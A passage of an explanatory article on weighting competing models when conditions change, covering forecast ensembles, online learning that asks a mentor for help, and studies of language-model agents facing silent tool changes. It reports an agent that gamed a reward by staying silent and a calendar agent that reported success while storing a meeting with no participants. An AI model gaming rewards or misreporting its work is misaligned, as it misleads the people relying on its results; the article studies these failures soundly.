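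The other study, *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA* (Colonna, Nane and colleagues, 2022), tested whether forecasts expressed the right amount of uncertainty. It covered 22 models' four-week forecasts of deaths in 49 states during 2021. Each model's weight in a state depended on how often outcomes fell within its stated ranges and how narrow those ranges were. A statistical test of calibration rejected the weighted combination in none of the states, the Hub's median in 12, and an equally weighted combination in almost three quarters. The test would reject a perfectly calibrated forecast in about 2 of the 49 states by chance.

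However, that comparison is not a fair test of prediction, because Colonna and colleagues calculated the weights from the same weeks they used to test the combination. A working system has to set its weights before the outcomes are known. Even so, the Hub's median had a higher typical score when the scoring also counted how narrow the ranges were (0.32 against 0.21).

The three studies' results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The two that favored weighting covered only deaths, and Ray and colleagues also found that weighting helped with deaths. None of the three found that a model's accuracy in forecasting cases carried over reliably from one phase of a wave to the next.

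### Electricity forecasts through lockdown

In electricity forecasting, weights based on performance coped well with an abrupt change. In the French study by Obst and colleagues, six new models, including the Saturday model, joined six older ones when lockdown began, so half the weight moved to the new models at once. The older models shared the other half in proportion to their previous weights.

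A model corrected with data from Italy, where lockdown had begun a week earlier, then gained a large share of the weight alongside the Saturday model. On the first two days, the Italian correction cut the typical error from 3,005 to 1,984 megawatts. But Italian demand recovered sooner than French demand, and from mid-April the corrected model's error was 6.09%, against 3.12% for the ordinary model. By then most of the weight had moved to models that were learning from French lockdown data.

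| Average error | First month of lockdown | Mid-April to early June |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 2.73% | 1.59% |
| Weighted combination without the Saturday model | 3.01% | 1.44% |
| Weighted combination with the Saturday model | 2.54% | 1.49% |

In the first month, the weighted combination beat the best single model only when it included the Saturday model, so the choice of models mattered as much as the rule for weighting them. Later the Saturday model had an error of 8.40% on its own, but keeping it raised the combined error by only 0.05 percentage points because weight had shifted to the other models. Obst and colleagues did not compare the combination with a plain average, so the study does not show how much of the benefit came from the weights rather than from averaging alone.

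*State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition* (de Vilmarest and Goude, 2021) describes how two of the same researchers then won a forecasting competition for an undisclosed location. Over 30 days in early 2021, a weighted combination of 28 models had an average error of 10.9 megawatts, compared with 11.2 for the best single model. During the competition, the researchers kept changing their method by hand, partly in response to the last few days or weeks. On one day they relied on a single model because it had been by far the best over the previous week. Their final error was 10.84 megawatts, but it would have been 10.51 if they had kept the weighted combination they started with.

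De Vilmarest and Goude concluded that they should have trusted the combination. The test was short, and some of the manual changes were made for other reasons, such as removing two models with a bug, so the 3% increase in error can't all be due to chasing recent results. The combination also used recent results, but it followed a fixed rule that spread its weight over many models, whereas the manual changes could give a few good days a very large effect.

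### When recent success carries over

The gap between the models has to be large, and it has to last longer than the system needs to detect it. By the earlier formula, a system comparing models with accuracies of 0.70 and 0.50 needs about 31 rounds to cut its chance of choosing the worse one to 5%. If the accuracies are 0.70 and 0.65, it needs about 470. If the regime is likely to end before then, the models' record is of little use. A designer can estimate the gap's size and duration from past data. In the Hub's data, the gaps between models lasted for forecasts of deaths but could reverse within weeks for forecasts of cases.

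Scores also have to arrive promptly. Electricity forecasters learn the true demand within about a day, so the weights can follow a change that lasts for weeks. A forecast of cases four weeks ahead can't be scored until four weeks later, when a wave may have already turned. Ray and colleagues suggest making the weights depend on current conditions, such as whether cases are rising or falling, so that a model that predicts growth well gains weight at the start of the next wave. This amounts to bringing back a model that worked before, and requires data from several waves.

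Finally, the pool has to contain a model that suits the new regime. Otherwise, a good record may only identify the model that was best adapted to the old one. Equal weights are not necessarily safe in this situation either. In *Robust Satisficing Ensemble*, Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin (2026) combined eight language models that sorted questions into six categories, then changed the test so that every question came from the category the models found hardest. Equal weights gave 61.7% accuracy and weights based on past accuracy gave 62.1%. On a similar task with film reviews, the figures were 25.1% and 24.5%.

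They did better by choosing weights in advance for stability. Their method sets a target τ for the loss under the original mix of categories, then looks for the weights with the smallest κ such that, for every possible mix,

loss ≤ τ + κ × (distance between the new mix and the original one)

A small κ means that performance declines slowly as conditions change. These weights, set without any results from the new conditions, gave an accuracy of 72.0% on the questions and 36.3% on the reviews. A higher target for τ gave more protection against severe change, up to a point, but lowered accuracy when nothing changed.

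The method needs labelled examples from every category, and it guards only against changes in how common the categories are. The experiment was also deliberately extreme. When Cetinkaya and colleagues set the weights on news headlines from 2012 to 2015 and tested them on later headlines, the stable weights were 78.8% accurate, compared with 78.1% for weights that minimised the average loss on the older headlines.

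## Acting only where trusted models agree, and otherwise asking for help

Weights chosen for stability reduce the damage when conditions change, but as with every rule so far, the system still acts in every round. That is reasonable if later successes can make up for a mistake. If one mistake can end the run, the system also needs the option of not relying on its own judgement.

### When one error is enough

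In the two-model example, where A is right for 100 rounds and then B for the next 100, fixed share loses only about 12.3 in total. Suppose the system picks one model to act on in each round, using its weights as probabilities. In the 100 rounds after the change, it picks A between nine and ten times on average. If each of those picks has a 10% chance of causing a fatal accident, the chance of at least one is 63%. With a detector that restarts the weights two rounds after the change, the chance is still 31%. A system that learns of the change only from its losses must incur some before it can react.

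Low regret does not rule this out. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) points out that a system's regret per round can shrink towards zero while it makes any number of serious mistakes, as long as they become rare enough.

### Taking the lowest probability

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, propose a system that acts only as far as its credible models agree. Each model here predicts what a mentor would do, by giving every possible action a probability. The system weights the models by Bayes' rule, using only the rounds in which the mentor chose the action. Each round has three steps:

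1. The system ranks the models by weight. It keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction c of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it.
2. It gives each action the lowest probability that any kept model assigns to it.
3. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, it asks the mentor, who then chooses the action.

Suppose c is 0.05 and the system keeps three models of how a mentor drives:

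| | Weight | Continue | Slow down | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.60 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 0.30 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Model 3 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Lowest probability | | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |

The system continues with probability 0.1, slows down with probability 0.2 and asks for help with probability 0.7. A weighted average of the same three models would continue with probability 0.71, because model 3 has so little weight. Under Cohen and colleagues' rule, a model's exact weight doesn't matter if it is above the cutoff.

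The guarantee requires one of the models to be exactly right about the mentor. If that model starts with weight w, the chance that the system ever drops it is at most c/w. While the system keeps it, no action can get a higher probability than the mentor would give it, because the lowest number in a column cannot exceed the true model's number. An action the mentor would never take therefore gets probability zero. The protection is much weaker for events that the mentor would rarely cause. If such an event has probability p under the mentor, the bound falls only in proportion to 1/(log(1/p))³ when p is very small.

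The system also asks less often over time. Cohen and colleagues prove that the cubed probabilities of asking in each round have a finite expected sum over an endless run. With K possible actions, this sum is at most K(24/w + 12)/c³. For K = 2, w = 0.01 and c = 0.0001, the bound is about 5 × 10^15, which is too large to help estimate a realistic number of questions.

Their toy simulation needed far fewer. The mentor chose restaurants for three demanding clients of a travel agency, and the system had about half a million models of how she chose. Over 32,768 rounds it asked about 487 questions on average, on roughly 4% of the occasions when a client wanted a recommendation. No client left in any of the 20 runs. The mentor's habits never changed, so the simulation did not test a regime change.

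### Disagreement as an early warning

The detectors described earlier mostly need outcomes, but models can disagree as soon as they receive a new kind of input. Models that still have high weights have all fitted the past data, so they tend to agree on situations like those in the data. Nothing has forced them to agree on unfamiliar inputs, so if a regime change brings some, their predictions may diverge before anyone knows which is right.

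Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, built an alarm on this principle for settings such as hospitals, where the true outcomes may arrive late or never. They train a classifier that can produce many slightly different versions of its predictions. On familiar data, they repeatedly measure how often each version disagrees with the main classifier and record the highest rate. In use, the alarm goes off if the highest rate on new data exceeds, say, 95% of the recorded rates, so it gives a false alarm about 5% of the time when nothing has changed.

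On medical and image data, monitoring disagreement between models detected harmful changes about as well as existing methods, and raised few alarms over harmless ones. A test that looks only for a change in the inputs cannot tell the two apart. The proof that disagreement can do so depends on assumptions about how the data change. If the inputs look the same and only the correct response is different, the models may continue to agree.

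### Why an average is not enough

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show why averaging over models gives poor protection in new situations. Developers often train a language model to earn reward while limiting how far it departs from a second model that imitates people. In an unfamiliar situation, a Bayesian imitator can't rule out much, so it assigns some probability to simple behaviour that no person would show. Training for reward can then amplify that behaviour without exceeding the limit.

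They tested this with an agent that played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. Under the looser of two limits, the agent learned to say nothing, because the student then said nothing either, and its empty reply earned half the maximum reward. A judge model preferred the original imitator's teaching to this agent's in 89% of comparisons.

Using the lowest probability instead of the average would in theory prevent this, but Cohen and colleagues had no practical way to compute it for a large model. A small ensemble could stand in for the full set of credible models, but they are reluctant to recommend using one where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant hypothesis.

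### Pessimism about outcomes

The same idea works for models that predict rewards. The agent in Cohen and Hutter (2020), *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, considers only its most probable world models, taking enough of them to cover a set share of the total weight, such as 95%. It scores each plan by the lowest expected reward under any of these models, and chooses the plan with the highest score. It asks the mentor for help when the mentor seems likely to do clearly better, or when every plan scores zero.

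Cohen and Hutter prove that if the share is close enough to 100%, the agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before. This holds even for disasters its designers did not think of. For any such event, they construct a model that matches the true one until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Because the two models make the same predictions until then, their weights stay in the same ratio, and no data from before the event can rule out the pessimistic one. As long as the agent keeps that model, any plan that causes the event at once has a worst-case reward of zero.

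The theorem applies to remedies as well as disasters, so if a regime change requires an action with no precedent, the mentor will probably have to take it first.

### Survival as a product

Plaut, Zhu and Russell measure success by the chance of surviving the whole run. This is the product of the chances that the system's action avoids catastrophe in each round, given that none has happened yet. A risk of 0.1% per round leaves only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds. To keep the total risk over those rounds to 1%, the risk per round must be about 0.001%. The system never observes these risks and learns only from what the mentor does when asked.

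The system can still apply what it learns in similar situations. Plaut and colleagues assume that if it copies the mentor's action from another situation, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs by at most L times the distance between the two situations from the chance it would have with the mentor's choice for the current one.

Even so, they first prove a negative result. If the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of rounds, catastrophe becomes almost certain in the worst case as runs get longer, even with a perfectly safe mentor. The proof divides the possible inputs into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and the mentor's answer in one section gives no information about the others.

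If a system faces a million rounds divided into 10,000 sections, with L = 1, and can ask 1,000 questions, at least 9,000 sections contain no question. The system has to guess in those sections and takes about 450,000 wrong actions. Each wrong action carries an average risk of only 0.0025%, but the chance of surviving all of them is about 1 in 77,000.

The system can do much better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One sufficient condition is a limit on the number of mistakes that an opponent could force a good learner to make about policies in that class. Plaut and colleagues then use exponential weights over candidate policies, with two reasons to ask:

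1. With a small fixed probability, the system asks the mentor and reduces the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
2. Otherwise, it picks a policy at random, with probabilities equal to the weights, and looks up the action that policy recommends.
3. If it has no record of the mentor taking that action in a similar situation, it asks. If it has one, it acts.

The exponential weights algorithm limits how often the system departs from the mentor's choice, and the similarity check limits the danger of each departure. As runs get longer, the system's extra risk compared with the mentor falls towards zero, and so does the share of rounds in which it asks for help.

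### Actions that cannot be undone

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this result to environments where each action affects which situations come next and nobody resets the system after a mistake. In one example, a system must choose between two untried actions, one of which leads to high reward forever ("Heaven") and the other to low reward forever ("Hell"). Without help or prior knowledge, it can only guess.

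Ordinary regret also leaves out most of the damage from guessing wrong. It compares the system with its reference policy in the same situations, and in Hell every action is equally bad, so a system there adds no further regret. The 2025 paper instead compares the system's run with a separate run by the mentor from the same starting point. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the system reaches Hell, the gap grows in every later round.

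The algorithm is almost the same as before. The proof shows that the system's average reward per round falls short of the mentor's by at most about the total extra risk of catastrophe in the earlier problem. If that risk is 0.01, for example, the average shortfall is at most about 0.01 per round, on a scale from 0 to 1. Both the shortfall per round and how often the system asks questions fall towards zero as runs get longer.

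This requires a mentor with a fixed policy from a known class. The system must also observe its situation fully and judge perfectly how similar two situations are. Even then, it may need to ask many questions. If n numbers describe each situation, the bound on questions over T rounds grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants, the bound for a million rounds is about 32,000 questions when n = 1 and 534,000 when n = 10. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest that starting with recorded examples could considerably reduce the number of questions.

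A fixed policy can handle a regime change that shows up in the inputs, such as fog that makes camera images unlike any the system has on record. If the inputs look familiar but the correct response has changed, the similarity check won't detect the change, and the system may repeat the mentor's outdated answer.

### When the models are wrong together

Agreement is weak evidence if the models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Random wrong answers would match a third of the time, but two models with no publicly known connection gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. More accurate models also tended to make more similar errors.

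Forecasts show the same pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three language models on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters. If three forecasters are equally accurate and their errors average zero, averaging their forecasts cuts the expected squared error by only 15% when the errors have a correlation of 0.77, and by 67% when they are independent.

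Shared errors do less harm to a system that requires all its models to agree than to one that takes a majority vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, so a system that answered only when all 15 agreed could have been wrong on at most 1.6%, although it might have had to ask for help with many of the others.

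A regime change can still make every model wrong in the same direction. This happened to the ordinary French demand forecasts when lockdown began, so their agreement would have been misleading.

Designers can also make models differ on purpose. *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (2026) hides a different random part of the input from each model, so that some keep working if a sensor fails. The ensemble then retrains its models on their combined answer, without a mentor. In simulated control tasks, it recovered from a shifted sensor reading, a failed sensor and growing noise, while ensembles whose models all received the full input did not.

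This is good evidence that some changes don't require outside help. But in these tests the rest of the input still contained enough information to act correctly. If the correct response itself had changed, retraining on the combined answer could have reinforced the mistake.

### When the system has dropped the right model

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's guarantee covers a regime change only if one of the models predicted it. Suppose the mentor acts as model A recommends for 100 rounds and as model B recommends from then on, and that A and B always recommend different actions. If the system's only models are "A throughout" and "B throughout", they disagree in the first round, so the system asks the mentor, and the answer rules out "B throughout". With only one model left, no disagreement can arise, so the system never asks again and never learns that the mentor would act differently after round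 100.

The system could instead consider every possible sequence of A and B, with the starting weights that fixed share implies for α = 0.01. The correct sequence, "A for 100 rounds, then B", starts with a weight of about 0.0009. To keep the chance of dropping this sequence under 1%, the cutoff c has to be under 0.000009. But a sequence that switches after 50 rounds has the same starting weight. In every round before the change, the system therefore keeps one sequence that uses A and another that uses B. Each action has zero probability under one of them, so the system asks for help every time.

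Each answer rules out only the sequences that were wrong in that round. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the system learns very slowly if many models are each wrong in a different round. The right cutoff depends on the starting weight of the true model, and they have no general method for estimating it.

Asking questions at random, as Plaut and colleagues' algorithm does, is a compromise. It reveals a change in the mentor's behaviour even if all the models agree, but at a rate of one question per 100 rounds, detecting the change takes 100 rounds on average.

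### When the mentor is wrong, slow or absent

All these guarantees are relative to the mentor. If the mentor does not understand the new regime either, the system may faithfully copy an outdated policy. The mentor's role also matters. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor who only watches and intervenes may not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if they could be trusted never to take those actions themselves.

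*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) lets the system correct an expert's answer instead of obeying it. In its regret bound, the loss from learning how to respond to answers depends on how many answers the system requests, not on the total number of rounds. But the system needs evidence of an expert's errors to learn when the expert is wrong, and that evidence comes too late if the first error is fatal.

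Deciding when to ask is also hard in practice. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) trained agents on simulated tasks, then tested them on changed versions where they could hand control to an expert for a penalty. The researchers compared 23 methods of learning when to hand over across 19 environments, and none was consistently best. All performed substantially worse than a near-optimal policy that the researchers found by training directly on the test conditions.

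Even a correct answer can arrive too late. A car at 110 kilometres per hour travels about 60 metres while waiting two seconds for an answer. Delays may be longest just after a regime change, because many systems can meet unfamiliar inputs on the same day and ask the same few people for help.

If nobody can answer, the system may have to do nothing. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study a system that can only act or abstain when losses have no upper limit. They prove that a system that always acts in the first round, however strange the input, can have infinite expected regret. Their method acts only in situations close enough to familiar ones, and stops where the results show that acting does harm. If the inputs keep coming from the same distribution, its regret per round falls towards zero.

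After a severe regime change, however, every input may be far from anything familiar. Liaw and Plaut prove that no method can then guarantee low regret, because the system learns nothing by abstaining and could cause a disaster by acting. The cautious choice is to keep abstaining, but doing nothing is not always safe. It may be safe for a surgical robot that has not yet made a cut, but not for a car in the fast lane.

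## How language-model agents adapt when the rules change

A language-model agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a calendar or a file system. Its competing assumptions about the environment are stored in its parameters, which training has fixed, in its context (the conversation and tool results so far), and in notes it has saved from earlier tasks. The agent rarely keeps a list of models with a weight for each, and no number shows how much each source influences it, so researchers have to infer this from what the agent does when the sources conflict.

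*Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that scheduled a meeting and listed the participants in a field called "attendees". The calendar service then renamed the field "guests" without notice. For the next meeting, the agent used "attendees" again, even though the tool description it received listed "guests". The service accepted the request, ignored the unknown field and stored a meeting with no participants, and the agent reported success. An agent that had never done the first task correctly used "guests".

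When the rules change, an agent may fail to notice, notice but carry on as before, or throw out knowledge that is still valid. A single wrong answer rarely shows which of these happened.

### What counts as adaptation

*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys systems that adapt through their context while their parameters stay fixed. Run and Ding argue that a good average score, or success on new tasks, does not show that a system can adapt to change. Better evidence includes how quickly it recovers after a change, how much outdated context harms it, and whether it can reuse old context when an earlier regime returns.

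A model can predict choices well and still adapt poorly when the rules change. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested Centaur, a version of the language model Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on human choices in psychology experiments. In one task, one option paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the odds swapped after 50 rounds. Centaur predicted a simulated learner's next choice better than the original Llama did. But when Centaur made the choices itself, it adapted less well, and in some runs it never switched. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice is wrong only the few times the learner switches, so it can score well without being able to adapt.

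### Card sorting

Psychologists use the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task to test how people respond when a rule changes. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave a version of it to 120 people and five language models. In each of 64 rounds, the player matched an item to one of four cards by colour, shape or number of symbols, and was told only whether the match was right. The rule changed after eight correct matches in a row, and players knew that it could change but not when.

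Four of the five language models made most of their errors by continuing to apply the old rule. People and the fifth model, DeepSeek-R1, made mostly other kinds of errors. Yet those four models also got more matches right than people did.

These results are compatible, because even an ideal player's errors would come mainly from persisting with the old rule. The player has to get one match wrong under that rule to learn that it has changed. It then has an even chance of trying the wrong one of the two remaining rules, which adds half an error of another kind on average. (This ignores items that match a card in more than one way.) The mix of errors therefore does not show that the language models were stuck on the old rule.

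The study is also dated, since it used June 2024 to April 2025 versions of GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. And a deployed agent usually gets no warning that the rules may change.

### Missing the change, or seeing it and carrying on

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models without such a warning. Agents used measurements of the situation to choose among four actions, and a hidden rule determined which action was best. They could try out invented cases before deciding on real ones. Partway through, one measurement that mattered was replaced by another, and the effect of a third was reversed.

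The agents' scores for identifying what had changed ranged from 6% for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, to 64% for Gemini-3.8-Flash, with GPT-6 Sol at 48%. Removing the change raised overall scores by an average of 6.2 points, on a scale where 0 is random choice and 100 is perfect. GPT-6 Sol scored 61.9 with the change and barely higher without it, so its main difficulty was learning the rule in the first place.

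Other agents run into clear evidence of a change and still do not adapt. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models tasks on a computer's command line, then altered something that a successful attempt had relied on, for example by making a folder read-only. The agents had no earlier experience of these computers, so their mistaken assumptions came largely from training. Success rates fell by 30.7, 26.0 and 16.5 percentage points on three sets of tasks. The agents often saw signs of the change, such as an error message, but did not work out the cause. Those that adapted poorly tended to repeat the failed approach and give up early.

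Agents recovered a substantial part of their lost performance when they were told what had changed, and training on altered environments also helped. Singh and colleagues kept only changes that broke the original solution, so the drops in performance do not measure how often an ordinary software update would cause failure.

### When experience is worse than none

The calendar agent got no error message. Xu and colleagues studied such silent changes with six language models, using a calendar, a task list and a mail service. In one set of tests, the documentation was incomplete. It might state that priority runs from 1 to 4, for example, without explaining which end is highest. The results were:

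| Agent's earlier experience | Success on the final task |
|---|---|
| None | 63% |
| One task, same version of the service | 100% |
| One task, before the change | 23% |

Even with complete documentation, agents with outdated experience failed on most tasks. Their success rate fell with more experience, from 46% after one earlier task to 33% after three and 26% after ten. Agents with experience checked the documentation before acting in at most 6% of runs, whether or not their experience was still valid. Most failures therefore came from not checking. In one run, however, the agent noted that the tool description no longer listed a field, then used it anyway: "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same."

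Announcing that the service had been updated raised success only from 46% to 50%. An instruction to read the documentation, placed next to the request, raised it to 99%, but barely helped when the documentation lacked the answer. Having the agent read back what the service had stored was more dependable. Success was 91% with complete documentation and 69% with incomplete documentation, though the agent needed more than twice as many calls to the language model.

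### Agents that keep notes through several changes

These experiments mostly test one change at a time. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) follows agents through longer series of tasks. Its benchmark, ReScopeBench, has 352 tasks in 18 simulated environments, including railway ticketing, medical appointments and robot deliveries. Each environment has 16 to 32 tasks in a fixed order, with one to three unannounced changes. Agents have limited budgets, so they can't look everything up again for every task.

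Huang and colleagues tested 20 language models, each with and without notes and records from earlier tasks. The scores below are out of 100:

| | All tasks, without notes | All tasks, with notes | First task after a change, with notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 25.9 | 81.1 | 50.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25.9 | 77.5 | 42.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.9 | 75.0 | 46.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.6 | 66.2 | 30.3 |

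Even the strongest models of late 2026 did much worse just after a change. The benefit of keeping notes, measured as the score with them minus the score without, fell by 36.0 points when a change affected locations or identifiers, by 36.6 when it affected which tools would complete a task, and by 40.3 when it replaced resources such as train services. By the fourth task after a change, the benefit was back to within 0.2 points of its earlier level for changed locations and identifiers, but was still 8.7 points lower for changed tools.

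In environments with three changes, the average score over the four tasks starting at each change rose from 68.6 for the first change to 70.5 for the second and 72.5 for the third. This does not show that agents learned to recover faster, because the tasks and the changes differed, and the agents had had longer to build up their notes by the later changes.

#### Revising only what is out of date

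Huang and colleagues tested whether agents revised their notes selectively, using 487 cases in which the notes had been right about everything that was going to change and at least one thing that would stay the same. The notes contained 21% of the new information after the first affected task and 65% after the fourth. Throughout, they retained between 88% and 91% of the information that was still valid. So the agents discarded little valid knowledge, and the larger problem was that they were slow to correct outdated information.

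Some of the delay occurred because agents had not yet come across the new information. In the file-system environment, the researchers could check whether agents had seen it. By the fourth task, agents had seen it in 118 cases, but in 26 of those their notes lacked it. In 12 they had never recorded it correctly, and in 14 they had recorded it and then lost it. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B wrote new identifiers in one file and left the old ones in another, so its notes contradicted each other.

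GPT-5.5 handled one change well. A delivery folder had moved, and the agent's first attempt with the old location failed. It saved a warning that its record was out of date. Two tasks later, it looked up the new location, replaced that one item and kept five others that were still correct. It then reused the record for five later deliveries without checking again.

An agent can also do worse by doubting accurate notes. In one task, agents had a budget of 17 units and four corrections to make. Each correction used 2 units and each lookup used 5. GPT-5.4 had all the correct information in its notes, along with a warning about one of the records. It used 15 units on three lookups, which left enough for only one correction. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 relied on their notes and made all four corrections.

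### Errors that return through memory

Deleting a mistaken rule from an agent's notes may not remove its influence. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how such a rule can shape the agent's actions, which are then recorded. When the agent later draws lessons from those records, it may write the same rule again. The paper reports associations consistent with this cycle but does not establish how often it happens.

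A remedy called Anti-Persistence stores only raw records of what the agent did and how it turned out. For each new task, the agent retrieves relevant records, writes fresh advice from them if that seems useful, and deletes the advice afterwards. Across three benchmarks and three language models, average success was 59.9% with this method, compared with 53.5% when agents simply retrieved old records, 49.0% when they stored rules and summaries, and 49.3% when they stored both. On household tasks, keeping the advice instead of deleting it cut success from 54.7% to 26.7% for Llama-4-Scout, but only from 96.0% to 92.7% for Qwen3-Coder-Next.

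The rules of these benchmarks never changed, so the experiments do not test the remedy after a regime change. Raw records from an old regime can also be outdated, and new advice based on them would repeat the old rule. The agent would still need a way to favor newer records or recognize which regime each came from. *CRAFT* (2026) tested a method for handling stale memories in a robot agent. After unannounced rule changes, the method raised the robot's average utility by only 0.027, though it did no harm when the rules stayed the same.

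### How far the comparison with weights goes

An agent that repeats an outdated call behaves most like exponential weights, the rule that the five answers try to improve on. Both change more slowly after a longer run of success under the old rules. Exponential weights recovers as losses arrive, but an agent that never checks what the service stored may see no loss. Using stored notes is also similar to bringing back old models, except that agents often use the notes when the old regime has not returned.

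Some agents spread their calls across several tools rather than relying on one. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) gave agents three interchangeable groups of scheduling tools, only one of which worked at a time. GPT-5.5 usually called several groups in each round, which resembles giving competing models nearly equal weight. When a group that had never worked before became the working one, GPT-5.5 completed 87% of tasks, compared with 66% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which more often settled on one routine. Calling several groups was safe because a failed call did no damage, but it used extra calls.

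Ye then told the models to reuse the tool that had last succeeded and to switch groups after a failure. On a measure of how consistently calls went to the group that was working, GPT-5.5 rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 0.38 to 0.74. Two weaker models barely improved. Capable agents can therefore follow a simple reweighting rule stated in words, even if they do not apply one by default.

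The comparison with explicit weights breaks down in several places:

- Weights sum to 1, so raising one lowers the others. An agent can add a correct note and leave the contradictory one in place.
- A weight always affects the output, but a note may not. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), agents had the latest correct value in their retrieved memory in 55 test cases and failed to act on it in 25.
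- The position of a piece of text can matter as much as its content. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the instruction that gave 99% success next to the request gave 29% in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context.
- Explicit rules usually move weight between whole models, whereas an agent can correct one fact and keep the rest, as GPT-5.5 did with the delivery folder.

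An agent's choices can also hide a real shift in the probabilities behind them. *S1CogBench* (2026) tested a model called Minitaur on a choice between two options whose payoffs reversed from time to time. The probability it gave to one option varied between 0.56 and 0.93, but it picked that option in all 800 rounds.

Developers can avoid some of this uncertainty by placing explicit weights outside the language model. Anti-Persistence uses such weights to choose how an agent uses old records. It scores four methods by their past results on similar tasks, discounts older results, and adds a bonus for methods it has seldom tried. With Qwen3-Coder-Next on household tasks, a discount factor of 0.998 gave 96.0% success, compared with 88.7% for no discounting and 87.3% for a factor of 0.99. The selector has no regret guarantee, and it controls only how the agent uses its records, so the language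 model may still not follow the advice it receives.

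## Whether every model can be scored

Weighting rules can only act on the losses they receive. The calendar agent that stored a meeting with no participants received no loss, so nothing prompted it to change. A model's loss can also be missing because the system used a different model in that round. When a model judges what is good, there may be no true loss to observe, only people's opinions of the result.

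### What an unused model hides

Researchers call learning under partial feedback a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits, because a gambler learns only what the chosen machine pays.

Suppose model A loses 0.5 in every round, while model B loses 1 in each of the first 100 rounds and nothing afterwards. A system that uses only A records a loss of 0.5 both before and after the change, so no detector can find the change in that record. The system would detect A getting worse, but it has to try B to find out that B has improved.

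The system therefore has to keep using models that it believes are worse. EXP3, a standard algorithm, picks a model at random, with probabilities equal to the weights. It divides the observed loss by the probability of that choice and counts the loss of every other model as zero. If a model has a 5% chance of being picked and a loss of 1, its estimated loss is 20 when it is picked and zero otherwise, which averages to the true value of 1.

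These estimates are right on average but noisy. For exponential weights adapted in this way, Daniely and colleagues give a regret bound of 2√(TN ln N). With 10 models and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 960, compared with 107 under full feedback. Fixed share also works with these estimates, but its bound on tracking regret grows by a factor of about √N. One observation per round is therefore enough to follow a few switches over a long run.

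### Why one observation is not enough on every interval

Low adaptive regret requires good performance on every interval. Daniely and colleagues prove that with one observation per round, no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows substantially more slowly than the length of the interval, if the guarantee must cover intervals of every length.

The proof needs only two models. Take a million rounds in which A always loses 0.5 and B always loses 1, and a system whose total regret is at most 2,500:

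1. Each use of B adds 0.5 to the regret, so the system uses B at most 5,000 times on average.
2. Divide the run into 10,000 blocks of 100 rounds. The average number of uses of B per block is at most one half, so in at least one block the system has an even chance or better of never using B.
3. Now change the environment so that B loses nothing in that block. If the system doesn't use B there, it receives exactly the same losses as before and behaves in the same way. It loses 50 in the block, while B loses nothing.

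The expected regret on those 100 rounds is at least 25. Using B more often would shorten the vulnerable block but raise the regret over the whole run.

The general result follows from the same trade-off. Suppose a system could guarantee regret of about τ^0.9 on every interval of length τ. Its regret over the whole run would then be at most about T^0.9 and, by the same argument, its regret on some interval of about T^0.1 rounds would be a fixed fraction of that interval's length. For large T, this exceeds the guaranteed bound. The same contradiction arises for any exponent below 1.

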